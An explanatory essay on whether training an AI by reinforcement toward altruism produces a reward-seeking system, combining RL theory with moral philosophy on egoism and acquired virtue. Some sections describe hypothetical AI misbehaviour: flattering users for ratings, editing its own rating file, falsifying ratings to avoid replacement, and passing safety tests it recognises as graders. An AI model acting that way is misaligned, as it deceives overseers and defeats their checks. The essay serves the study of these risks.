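# Does Training an AI for Altruism Produce a Reward Maximiser?

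## What would it mean for an altruistic AI to have a reward-maximising core?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by scoring what they do and adjusting them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Companies use it to make language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, helpful and considerate. A developer who wanted an altruistic AI could use it too, by giving the system a high score whenever it left people better off.

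A common objection is that rewarding an AI for serving everyone cannot make it altruistic. If the AI serves everyone because doing so earns it reward, then it cares only about reward and will seem kind only while kindness is rewarded. On this view, the AI is a reward maximiser at its core, and its altruism is superficial.

A woman may be generous because her parents praised generosity when she was small, but it doesn't follow that she now gives in order to win praise. Similarly, reward could explain how an AI acquired a disposition even if the disposition doesn't aim at reward. Whether reward also becomes the aim is a separate question.

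### How a score shapes a policy

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose what to do in each situation. Formally, it is a function π(a | s) that gives the probability of each action a in situation s, and in modern systems a neural network computes it. The *reward*, r(s, a), is the number that a *grader* (a person, program or model) assigns during training to the system's action a in situation s.

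Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, explains the cycle with a thermostat that has to learn its job from nothing. The situation is the current room temperature, and the possible actions are heater on and heater off. The thermostat earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random and the temperature swings about. Over many rounds of observing, acting, receiving a reward and adjusting the policy, it settles on something sensible, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

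$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here t counts the steps up to a horizon T, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

The cycle is shorter for a language model. The developer starts with a network that has already learned to write by predicting text. The model receives a prompt and writes a reply, and the grader gives the whole reply one number. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make high-scoring replies more probable, and moves on to the next prompt. Asking a person about every reply would be slow, so the grader is often a *reward model*, a second network that has learned to predict which replies people prefer from their past choices between replies. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". It stands in for what the designer wants and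 can differ from it.

The training procedure uses the reward number to change the network, which need not receive that number as an input. The thermostat's finished rule includes a temperature but no term for the point it earned during training. A thermostat is too simple to have beliefs about its own scoring, but a language model that has read a great deal about how developers train such models is not, so the objection deserves a serious answer.

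### Three meanings of "reward maximiser"

Sometimes "reward-maximising" describes a system's history, meaning that the system was produced by a process that raises reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which warns against building highly capable autonomous agents, describes training as a search for a policy that maximises the rewards the AI expects in the future. Any chatbot that has been through reinforcement learning is a reward maximiser in this sense. An AI that sincerely cared about people would be one too, if reinforcement learning had made it, because the label doesn't specify what kind of policy the search found.

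Other writers mean *as-if reward maximisation*, in which an observer can find some function that the agent's behaviour maximises. A thermostat can be described as maximising the time a room spends near 70°F, and a devoted aid worker as maximising the relief of suffering. Some people argue that every agent maximises something in this sense, but fitting such a loose description does not make the aid worker selfish.

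The objection depends on a stronger claim, that the system is now *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking system represents the grader or the reward, and chooses actions based on what it believes will earn reward. This is the disputed meaning of "reward-maximising core", and the only sense in which having one would count against an AI's altruism.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses nearly this definition, though its experiments concern coding style and honesty, not altruism. The researchers add that a model can reliably earn high reward without any concept of reward, a point they take from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. They also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the setting. In ordinary chat, a model might follow rough habits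 about what satisfies users, yet it might reason explicitly about its grader when a task resembles its training tasks. If so, "core" is slightly misleading, because it suggests one hidden motive behind everything the system does.

A reward-seeker may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it may want approval to protect some other goal, for instance by keeping its developers from modifying it. The plain form of the objection is about the first kind. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seekers, because under oversight both behave according to their beliefs about what the grader rewards.

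Reward-seeking is also easy to confuse with *reward hacking*, which means obtaining high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Neither implies the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a coding model with a fixed habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped. This habit can earn high reward even if the model has never thought about the grader. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave impeccably for as long as it believes that good behaviour earns high reward. An Alignment Forum post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that people often conflate the two. It lists several motives that could lead to the same hack, including reward-seeking, a wish to appear successful, and a mix of smaller motivations.

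### Altruistic behaviour and altruistic motive

An action is altruistic in its effects if it benefits someone else. An altruistic *motive* is concern for that person's good for its own sake. Two neighbours may each drive an old man to hospital every week, one out of concern for him and the other hoping for an inheritance. They behave identically until the man changes his will and the neighbour who hoped to inherit stops coming.

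The neighbours differ in how each would act if the man still benefited but the driver no longer did. The same test applies to an AI, whether or not it feels anything, because a motive here is whatever the system's choices depend on. If the AI's actions change with its beliefs about what helps people, but not with its beliefs about what the grader rewards, its motive has the structure of a concern for people. If the reverse is true, its motive has the structure of reward-seeking. A real system could easily show some of both.

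### A helper with a thousand ratings

Suppose a charity trains an AI helper on 1,000 requests for advice. The recipient rates each reply 1 for good or 0 for bad, and that rating is the reward. In 990 of the cases, the reply that does the person most good also earns a 1. In the other ten, a different reply earns the 1. In one of these, a man asks about a plan to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. He would give a 1 to an encouraging answer that would cost him his savings, and a 0 to a frank answer that would protect him.

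The charity might end up with either of two policies. The first tracks welfare, always giving the reply that does the recipient the most good, and scores 990. The second tracks ratings, always giving the reply that the recipient will rate highest, and scores 1,000. A developer who saw only the totals would think the second policy was kinder, but its extra ten points all come from people it served badly.

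So the reward favours the rating-tracking policy, though by only one point in a hundred. How far training moves toward it depends on the procedure. The usual recipe for language models, as Lambert sets it out, subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

D_KL measures how far the new policy π has moved from the starting policy π_ref, and the developer chooses β, the weight of the penalty. If frankness and encouragement are the only possible replies in the restaurant case, and the starting model encourages the man with probability p, then the policy that maximises this expression encourages him more often than not whenever p is greater than 1/(1 + e^{1/β}). When β is 0.1, that threshold is about 1 in 22,000. The penalty therefore preserves frankness at the maximum only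 if the starting model almost never flattered anyone, but training may stop well short of the maximum. If flattery is very rare at the start, the model may never produce it in those ten cases, and training would then have no chance to reinforce it.

A perfect score of 1,000 would not prove that the helper seeks reward. It might represent the ratings and aim at them. It might care that people come away pleased, without thinking about ratings. Or it might have learned a set of habits, such as praising any plan that a person seems attached to. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs will feign good behaviour during training, names some of these possibilities. A "training saint" directly pursues the goal that the reward process specifies, while a "reward-on-the-episode seeker" values some part of the reward process itself. (An episode is roughly the stretch of activity over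 which training pushes the system to do well.) If the charity's ratings really measure whether people are pleased, then a training saint would aim to please people, and the man would still lose his savings. This failure comes from rating the wrong thing, and it can happen without any reward-seeking.

If we replace the ten awkward cases with ordinary ones, so that rating and welfare agree in all 1,000, both policies give the same replies and both score 1,000. Another 100,000 cases of the same sort would not separate their scores. In Carlsmith's example, if the only round gold things a model meets in training are gold coins, a model that pursues round gold things scores as well as one that pursues gold coins. Bengio and colleagues describe a well-known experiment in which something like this happened. An agent in a video game earned reward only for collecting a coin, which normally sat at the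 end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. The reward had been correct throughout, but the agent had not learned to pursue either the coin or the reward.

The experiment shows that a perfect score does not guarantee that a network has learned the intended aim, and that an unintended aim need not be reward itself. When several rules earn the same reward, other factors determine which one the network learns, such as what it had learned beforehand and which rule is easier to reach from there.

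### Absent, mistaken and corruptible graders

Suppose the charity puts the helper into service and stops collecting ratings. A welfare-tracking policy continues to serve the recipients' interests, but a helper that was seeking ratings no longer has any to earn. Højmark and colleagues argue that with no grader present, nothing ties such a system's behaviour to its developers' intentions any longer. Its behaviour may not change immediately, since Bengio and colleagues observe that a trained agent goes on acting for the rewards it has learned to anticipate, even if none ever arrive. A helper that always expects a rating might therefore go on pleasing people indefinitely. The danger is greater if the helper can tell that no rating is coming. It is greater still if the helper sought approval only to protect some other goal, because it then has no reason to keep up the service.

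Or suppose the ratings continue but the questions get harder, so that recipients judge the advice less well and rating and welfare agree in only 700 of 1,000 cases. The welfare-tracking policy serves all 1,000 people well but earns only 700, while the rating-tracking policy earns 1,000 but serves 300 people badly. Bengio and colleagues describe the general pattern, known as Goodhart's law, in which optimising a measure that correlates with a goal brings improvement at first, but past some point the correlation breaks and results get worse while the measure keeps rising. Agreement of 99 per cent in training is therefore only weak evidence that a more capable helper will serve people well when it faces unfamiliar requests.

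The gap is widest when the helper can change the ratings, for example by editing the file that stores them. A reward-maximising helper could then enter a thousand 1s and answer nobody. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish and grows into a grizzly strong enough to take the fish from its trainer's hand. A helper that cares about the recipients has no such reason to edit the ratings, because the edit alone does nothing for them. But it would still have a motive to falsify the ratings if it expected poor ones to lead the charity to replace it with something worse for the recipients.

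The difference also affects whether anyone can find and correct the fault. A safety test is a kind of grader, and a reward-seeker that recognises it as one has good reason to pass. Suppose the charity discovers the ten bad replies, corrects those ratings and trains the helper again. The helper now tells the man not to invest. It may now care about his savings, or it may have learned only that the grader now rewards frankness about restaurants.

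## Is every altruistic agent a reward maximiser by definition?

In the as-if sense of "reward maximiser", even a devoted aid worker counts as one. This sense is hard to set aside because a serious thesis in reinforcement learning comes close to it. The *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that having any goal or purpose is, in effect, maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. If he is right, this is true of altruistic purposes too, and the complaint that a kind AI is really maximising reward applies equally to kind people.

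### Which preferences a reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over *histories*, which are sequences of what an agent observes and does, and over gambles between histories. Take a volunteer, Rosa, who visits two housebound neighbours, Ann and Ben. Her preferences must first meet four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down for choice under risk in the 1940s:

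- Completeness: given any two prospects, Rosa prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble on A or C to a gamble on B or C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A or C is exactly as good to her as B.

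If she meets all four, there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks every gamble as she does. A reward function follows at once, because each step can earn the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened, and standard reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest experience. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of Rosa's preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on t alone. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when some utility function represents them and has the form

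$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where t·h is the history h with step t in front, and r is the Markov reward.

Some altruists fail these conditions. If Rosa cannot rank Ann's dignity against Ben's comfort, and is not indifferent between them, she violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. Rosa would violate continuity if she put her neighbours' survival before any amount of convenience, because no gamble that risks a death would then be as good to her as a safe but inconvenient day.

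A wish to be fair can break the fifth condition. Rosa has one visit to make on Monday and one on Tuesday. She wants her neighbours Ann and Ben to get one each and doesn't mind who comes first. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no Markov reward captures a task of this kind. Suppose M_A is the reward for visiting Ann on Monday, T_B is the reward for visiting Ben on Tuesday, and so on. If both fair schedules are best, then M_A + T_B and M_B + T_A both equal the highest possible total, V, so the four rewards sum to 2V. The unfair schedules, M_A + T_A and M_B + T_B, use the same four rewards, so their totals also sum to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so both must equal V, and visiting Ann twice earns as much reward as visiting each neighbour once. A designer can avoid this by recording Monday's visit as part of Tuesday's situation, so that the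 reward can depend on it.

Skalse and Abate (2024) give a more general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If an agent has several rewards to balance, such as one for each person's welfare, a single Markov reward can reproduce its ranking of policies only when that ranking comes from a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, a single reward therefore can't represent the aim of doing the best for whoever is worst off, or of giving one person's welfare absolute priority over another's. A single reward function also can't capture a requirement that people should always be *able* to do something, unless a designer tailors the function to one known environment. Skalse and Abate note that other learning algorithms can pursue many of these aims, so the limit comes from the reward format rather than from what a machine can learn.

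Strictly speaking, then, it is false that every altruist maximises reward, but some altruists could. If Rosa simply added up her neighbours' comfort, she could satisfy all five conditions. She would then maximise a reward function, and it would still be unclear why that should count against her.

### What the numbers leave out

The theorem starts with Rosa's preferences and derives a reward function from them. The function might give a point for each hour that Ann or Ben spends in comfort. Nobody awards these points, and Rosa need not know about them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward to a string of symbols, which has meaning only because it stands for something else. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the ordering of behaviour that the whole function represents, and many different functions represent the same ordering.

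The word "received" in Sutton's hypothesis is also ambiguous. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between a number that the agent could compute from its own observations and one that a designer supplies from outside. Their theorem covers both and doesn't require the agent to want the number in either case. A helper that cares about its clients and a helper that cares about its ratings could each satisfy the axioms, but the first would have a reward function that counts clients' welfare and the second would have one that counts ratings. The dispute about motive is entirely about this difference in reward functions.

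Representation is even easier under a weaker standard, where a reward function expresses a task whenever the desired policy is optimal under it. Skalse and Abate show that every fixed policy that involves no chance meets this standard, and they call the problem "rather trivial" when it is defined this way. The reward can be 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, so even a parked car would qualify as a reward maximiser.

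### Inferring a reward from behaviour

An observer might still hope to learn about an agent by finding the reward function that fits what it does. This is the aim of *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a policy, while the inverse problem starts with behaviour and searches for a reward. (Inverse reward design, a later relative, starts from the reward that a designer wrote down.) Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. If we label the policy's choice in every situation a₁, the condition is that for every alternative action a,

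$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0$$

Here R lists the reward in each situation, P_a holds the probabilities of moving between situations under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each situation under the policy. The inequality therefore requires that a₁ lead, on average, to situations at least as valuable as those a leads to.

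If R is the same everywhere, every situation has the same long-run value, so all actions are equally good and the inequality holds for any policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, gives the example of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Anything a researcher saw Rosa do over a year would therefore be consistent with her maximising a reward that is always zero.

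Ruling out constant functions doesn't remove the ambiguity. A common model of altruism adds the other person's payoff to one's own with a weight λ:

$$R=\text{own payoff}+\lambda\times\text{other's payoff}$$

At λ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at λ = 1 it counts the other's payoff as heavily as its own. Suppose Rosa chooses between pairs of payoffs, with hers written first and Ann's second, and picks (4,4) over (2,2). This choice fits every λ from 0 up, since (4,4) is better for both women. A choice narrows this range only when one woman gains and the other loses. If Rosa next picks (3,5) over (4,3), then 3 + 5λ must be at least 4 + 3λ, so λ is at least 1/2. If she also picks (3,5) over (1,6), then λ is at most 2.

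But the calculation assumes that the observer knows Rosa's own payoffs. If Ann's gratitude is worth 2 to Rosa and the observer has missed it, the first option in the second choice is actually (5,5), and a wholly selfish Rosa would pick it over (4,3). To estimate λ from behaviour, an observer has to simultaneously work out what each person enjoys.

### Separating altruism from personal tastes

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, tackle this joint problem. In their model, agent i in a group g of n agents has the effective reward

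$$R_{g,i}(s,\mathbf a)=r_i(s,a_i)+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\in g,\,k\ne i} r_k(s,a_k)$$

The *intrinsic reward* r_i covers what the agent likes for itself. The second term is the average of the others' intrinsic rewards, weighted by the agent's altruism level λ_i, which is negative for a spiteful agent. The model assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and that each is equally altruistic towards everyone.

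Villin and Dimitrakakis show that an observer who sees only one group generally cannot fully recover the agents' intrinsic rewards, even if the observer already knows every λ. If each agent appears in two groups and the two sets of companions behave differently enough, the observer can identify every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that agents play a noisy form of equilibrium, in which each responds to the others and takes better actions more often than worse ones. Having one more agent than the game needs can provide enough groups.

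Observing an agent with different partners helps us distinguish its altruism from its own tastes. Suppose a cook keeps passing onions to a colleague who loves making soup. She may enjoy passing onions, or she may want her colleague to enjoy himself. If we pair her with someone who has no interest in soup, the first explanation predicts that she will keep passing onions and the second predicts that she will stop. If we had seen her with only the first colleague, we could misjudge her altruism and still account for her behaviour by misjudging her tastes as well. Once we have seen her with both, that would require us to attribute different tastes to her with each colleague, but she has only one set of tastes.

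Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their methods on simulated agents. In random three-player games, their best method's error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with demonstrations from several groups and 0.352 with the same number from one group, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. They also simulated a kitchen with three chefs who ranged from selfish to slightly spiteful, inferred what each chef liked, and built AI partners with chosen altruism levels. When they used rewards inferred from all three pairings, making the AI more altruistic reliably made its partner better off. When they used rewards that a rival method had inferred from one pairing, it didn't help and sometimes did harm, because the AI was acting on a wrong estimate of what its partner wanted. The simulated agents were built to follow the model, so these results don't show that real people or language models have a stable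 λ.

### Whose desire it is and what it is for

People have long made a similar argument about one another. Whatever Rosa does, the argument goes, she does because she wants to, so when she visits Ann she is satisfying her own desire and really serving herself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* traces the argument to a 1726 sermon in which Bishop Joseph Butler set it out in order to reject it. The AI version replaces "her own desire" with "its own reward function".

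The usual reply is that the person who has a desire can be different from the person it is about. Rosa wants to ease Ann's loneliness, so the desire is Rosa's but it is about Ann. The philosopher C. D. Broad argued that although every impulse belongs to a self, it doesn't follow that every impulse aims at that self's happiness. Bernard Williams traced the mistake to two meanings of "satisfaction". A desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about, as when Ann has company, whereas a person is satisfied when she feels pleased. The argument works only if Rosa wants to feel pleased, but she wants Ann to have company.

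One can insist on calling any satisfied desire self-interest, but then the word loses its use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* contrasts a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others with one who pushes a comrade onto it to save himself. Both do what they most want, so on this usage they are equally selfish, and no observation could ever count against the theory. Calling every AI with a reward function selfish has the same defect. (Whether a kindness that someone *learned* through reward must stay selfish is a separate question, about where a desire came from.)

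Schmid (2010), in *Philosophical Egoism*, thinks this reply concedes too much because it accepts that people always act on their own desires, a view the philosopher Martin Hollis named "philosophical egoism". Schmid argues that someone who holds a door open or makes room on a park bench may act directly on the other person's desire. He says the intention must be the agent's own, but the desire behind it can be someone else's. Philosophers such as Philip Kitcher regard this as a confusion. The reply to the selfishness argument works whichever side is right, since it requires only that one's own desires can be about other people.

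### When reward and the other's good diverge

The same reward function can describe the cook who cares about her colleague and one who helps him only for money. If a manager pays a selfish cook λ for each unit of her colleague's welfare, her effective reward is her own payoff plus λ times the colleague's, exactly as if she cared about him. The method of Villin and Dimitrakakis would assign her the same λ as a sincere altruist, however many colleagues an observer paired her with. To tell the two apart, the observer has to change the pay while the colleague's needs stay the same.

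The psychologist Daniel Batson used this approach with people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he found that people who feel more empathy for someone also help more, then tested selfish explanations for this finding one at a time. If they help only to end their own distress, they should help less when they can easily escape it. If they help only to avoid other people's disapproval, they should help less in secret. Batson found neither effect. Critics have objected that the subjects may not have believed that leaving the room would end their distress. A later experiment testing this objection favoured Batson, though someone could still devise a selfish explanation that he hadn't tested.

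The arithmetic of λ also applies to an AI and its grader. Suppose the AI gives weight w to a person's welfare and weight g to the reward it expects, with neither weight negative. When the same reply is best for the person and earns the most reward, choosing it is consistent with any w and g. If the AI instead picks a reply that leaves the person 2 units better off and that it expects to earn 1 unit less reward, then 2w must be at least g. An AI with no concern for the person and any concern for reward would never pick that reply. The AI must expect to lose reward, because otherwise it has not chosen the person's welfare over reward. Researchers have begun to run tests of this kind on language models.

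## Can virtue taught by reward and punishment become unselfish?

Suppose that when Rosa was eight, her parents gave her a coin every time she sat with a lonely neighbour. She is now forty, her parents are dead, and she visits her neighbour Ann each week without being paid. Her kindness began as a way to earn coins. Does it still aim at some reward, or has she come to care about Ann?

Philosophers disagreed about people like Rosa long before anyone trained an AI. Some held that people stay virtuous only because of *sanctions*, the rewards and punishments that God, the law or other people attach to conduct. Others replied that acting well for a reward isn't virtue. Still others thought that a person can start acting well for the reward and come to want to do it for its own sake.

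### Virtue that depends on sanctions

In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon suggests that anyone with such a ring would do much the same, because people behave justly only for fear of being caught and punished. He makes the case as strongly as he can because he wants Socrates to answer it. The ring removes the risk of punishment but doesn't reduce the harm to the shepherd's victims, so someone who cared about them would have no new reason to harm them.

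John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), defined a morally good action as one that conforms to a law whose maker rewards obedience and punishes breaches. He recognised three such laws: God's, the state's, and the law of opinion, which neighbours enforce with praise and blame. The shepherd in Plato's *Republic*, whose ring makes him invisible, could escape punishment by the state and blame from his neighbours, but not punishment by God.

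William Paley went further in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), long a textbook at Cambridge. He defined virtue as benefiting mankind, in obedience to God, in order to gain everlasting happiness. If Rosa visited Ann without a thought of heaven, her visits would not be virtuous. Paley accepted that this makes duty a kind of prudence in which we consider what we will gain or lose in the next life as well as in this one.

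Paley's believer is fully a reward-seeker, but her conduct would be hard to fault because her judge sees everything and never rewards the wrong act. However, her conduct depends on her beliefs about that judge. If she loses her faith, she loses her reason to be good, even though the people she was helping still need her just as much.

Bernard Mandeville thought that society rewards virtue with flattery. In *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), he imagines early lawgivers who wanted people to restrain themselves for the public good but couldn't reward them all materially. Instead, they praised self-denial as the mark of a superior kind of person, and pride made people want to be that kind. Someone who has learned to admire himself for being good would still get this reward while wearing Glaucon's ring, when nobody could see him. Mandeville was just as suspicious of pity, arguing that a man who catches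 a baby about to fall into a fire does it to spare himself the pain of watching it fall.

### Whether a bribe can produce benevolence

The third Earl of Shaftesbury denied that any of this amounts to virtue. In *An Inquiry Concerning Virtue or Merit* (1699), he argued that a person restrained only by hope and fear is no more virtuous than a tiger on a strong chain is gentle. But he accepted that rewards could help form a virtuous motive, even though they could not be the motive itself. He thought a father who rewards his children, and punishes them mildly, can teach them good conduct that they later keep up for other reasons.

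Rewards may do harm if the child is already kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes experiments in which the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello watched 18-month-olds cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult had dropped. The children did this without prompting or reward, even when they had to leave a new toy or get past obstacles. The psychologists later found some evidence that rewarding such help weakened children's own motivation to help.

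In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, first published in 1725, Francis Hutcheson argued that a reward could never be enough to produce affection, because people can't call up an affection at will. If someone offers me a fortune to love a stranger, I can do the stranger favours and sincerely wish that I loved him, but the wish doesn't produce the love. At most, self-interest might lead me to pay attention to his good qualities, and affection might then arise by itself.

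This is a good argument that nobody can *decide* to care in return for payment, but a weaker argument that reward can't cause caring. Rosa's parents gave her a reason to spend many afternoons with the neighbour without ever asking her to love him, and those afternoons may have changed what she noticed and enjoyed. Reinforcement learning is even less like a bribe, because it can change a network without offering it anything.

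In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child, because honesty is good for trade. Kant calls a person's will *heteronomous* when they follow a rule because it gets them something they want. Such a rule binds them only as long as they want that thing. If cheating became profitable, the shopkeeper would have no reason to charge the child fairly.

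Kant's standard is stricter than altruism. He also denied moral worth to people who help others because they enjoy making them happy, since they act from inclination and not from duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ultimate desire to do one's duty is neither self-interested nor a desire for another person's well-being. Rosa may be an altruist if she visits Ann out of fondness, but she still fails Kant's test. She would pass it by visiting purely because she thinks she ought to, though that wouldn't make her an altruist.

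Joseph Butler made a different argument, about pleasure, in the same 1726 sermon in which he answered the claim that every desire serves its owner. Elliott Sober, a philosopher, and David Sloan Wilson, a biologist, later named this argument "Butler's stone". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Butler says we enjoy eating food but not swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure depends on already wanting something other than pleasure. Likewise, if Rosa is delighted when Ann recovers from an illness, she must have wanted Ann to recover.

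Sober and Wilson object that this shows only that Rosa has a desire for Ann's recovery. It doesn't show that the desire is basic. An egoist can accept everything Butler says and add a step at the beginning:

$$\text{desire for pleasure}\rightarrow\text{desire for Ann's good}\rightarrow\text{helping}\rightarrow\text{pleasure}$$

The objection shows that Butler's argument is not a proof, but he still gives us reason not to conclude that people help in order to feel good just because helping feels good. Hutcheson's point also makes the egoist's extra step look doubtful. If the pleasure comes only to someone who really wants Ann to be well, Rosa can't get it just by wanting the pleasure. She would first have to come to want Ann to be well in some other way.

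### How a means becomes an end

Aristotle described one way this can happen in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. People become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building. A child at first does them because adults make it pleasant to comply and painful to refuse. A virtuous person must also know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a settled character. One sign that she has become virtuous is that she enjoys acting this way. On this account, eight-year-old Rosa did a kind thing but not yet in the way a kind person would.

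In the eighteenth century, several writers proposed a mechanism for this change. The clergyman John Gay illustrated it with a miser in a short dissertation on virtue in 1731. People first want money for what it buys, but they connect it with those pleasures so often that money itself becomes pleasant, and a miser hoards coins he will never spend. Gay thought that concern for others develops in the same way. The physician David Hartley built a whole psychology on this process, *association*, in *Observations on Man* (1749). In his account, children have many of their pleasures in other people's company, and adults praise them for being generous, until generosity pleases them even when they expect nothing from it. John Stuart Mill used the miser again in *Utilitarianism* (1861) to argue that virtue begins as a means to happiness and can become part of the happiness a person wants.

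The miser's case suggests a way to tell whether the change has happened. He is cold and could buy a coat, but he would rather keep the money, even though he first wanted money for what it could buy. By the same standard, Rosa's concern for Ann has become independent of reward if she does what is good for Ann even when something else would bring her more reward.

But the miser is a worrying example for anyone who hopes to teach kindness, because he has come to love money, which was only useful as a proxy for other things. A child whose parents praise her for helping experiences several things at once: the other person's relief, the act of giving, her parents' smiles and her own pride. Association could attach her to any of them, so she might grow up caring whether people are all right, or needing applause. Gay, Hartley and Mill explain how a new end could arise, but a parent can't use their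 theory to predict which end it will be.

Mill's version raises a further doubt. He held that people who want virtue for its own sake want it because they find it pleasant to know they have it, or painful to know they lack it. If that means Rosa visits Ann to enjoy her own goodness, then association has only changed her reward from a coin to a feeling, and her motive is still selfish.

### Is the acquired desire still derivative?

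Sober and Wilson give a definition that helps here, which Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, takes as his starting point. A person wants M solely as a means to E if three things are true:

- She wants M.
- She wants E.
- She wants M only because she believes that getting M will help her get E.

A desire is *ultimate* if it isn't merely a means to satisfying other desires. When Rosa was eight, she wanted to sit with the neighbour only because she believed it would earn her a coin, so her desire was instrumental. At forty she has no such belief. Coins helped cause her desire to see Ann happy, but that desire is not for coins.

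The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction about evolution. Thirst may exist only because it helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but a thirsty person wants water and needn't have any view about genes. William James used the example of a steamship, which burns coal all the way across the ocean, though nobody thinks it makes the voyage in order to burn coal.

The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz (2019) think that a desire's origin also matters. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a desire for someone else's well-being is *classically* altruistic if it comes from a mechanism that evolved to benefit others, or if it arose by accident. It is *non-classically* altruistic if it comes from reward-based learning, because the learner has it only as a result of having benefited from it. They allow that this is still altruism,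 with a "taint" of egoism. However, their non-classical category also includes desires for others' good that are openly instrumental. It would cover both the girl who wanted her neighbour to be cheerful because cheerful neighbours meant coins and the woman who now wants the same for Ann with nothing to gain. Only the girl would lose her desire if the coins stopped, so we can't use the category to work out what either of them is aiming at.

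We can easily say that Rosa no longer expects coins, but it is harder to rule out that she expects a warm feeling. Sober and Wilson imagine a heroin addict who can get his drug only by helping people. However many people he helps, he isn't an altruist, and they think the same is true of someone hooked on the pleasure of helping.

Brunero disagrees. In his example, Alice wants her father to be healthy only as a means, because she believes that his health will make her mother happy. Barry also wants his father to be healthy, and having this desire gives him a warm feeling. The feeling comes from the desire itself, and Barry needn't have noticed the connection. If he didn't care about his father, his father's health wouldn't give him that feeling. The addict is like Alice, because a belief about how to get heroin guides what he does. Brunero concludes that when we learn that a desire brings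 inner rewards, we learn something about its causes and effects, but not whether its owner is pursuing those rewards.

We could test Rosa's motive by offering her a pill that would give her the same glow without the visit. If she would happily take it and stay at home, she has been using Ann much as the addict uses the people he helps. If she would still visit Ann, the glow is a by-product.

Sober and Wilson also consider which motive a process that selects on results would be likely to produce. They compare a parent who does whatever she believes will bring her the most pleasure and least pain with one who does whatever she believes will be best for her children. The pleasure-seeking parent will neglect a child in danger if she doesn't expect to feel bad enough about it, or if she expects to enjoy something else more. Since the other parent's motive doesn't depend on how she expects to feel,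 Sober and Wilson think that it is more reliable, and that natural selection is more likely to have produced it.

Brunero replies by describing a hybrid parent, who also does whatever she believes is best for her children but has that rule only because of the inner rewards it brings her. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so if the hybrid behaves just like the devoted parent, selection can't favour either. Sober and Wilson could insist that the two would behave differently in some situation. Brunero says psychologists could then look for the difference in an experiment, which Sober and Wilson had doubted. But the argument that the ordinary pleasure-seeking parent is less reliable still stands, because she does behave differently from the devoted parent.

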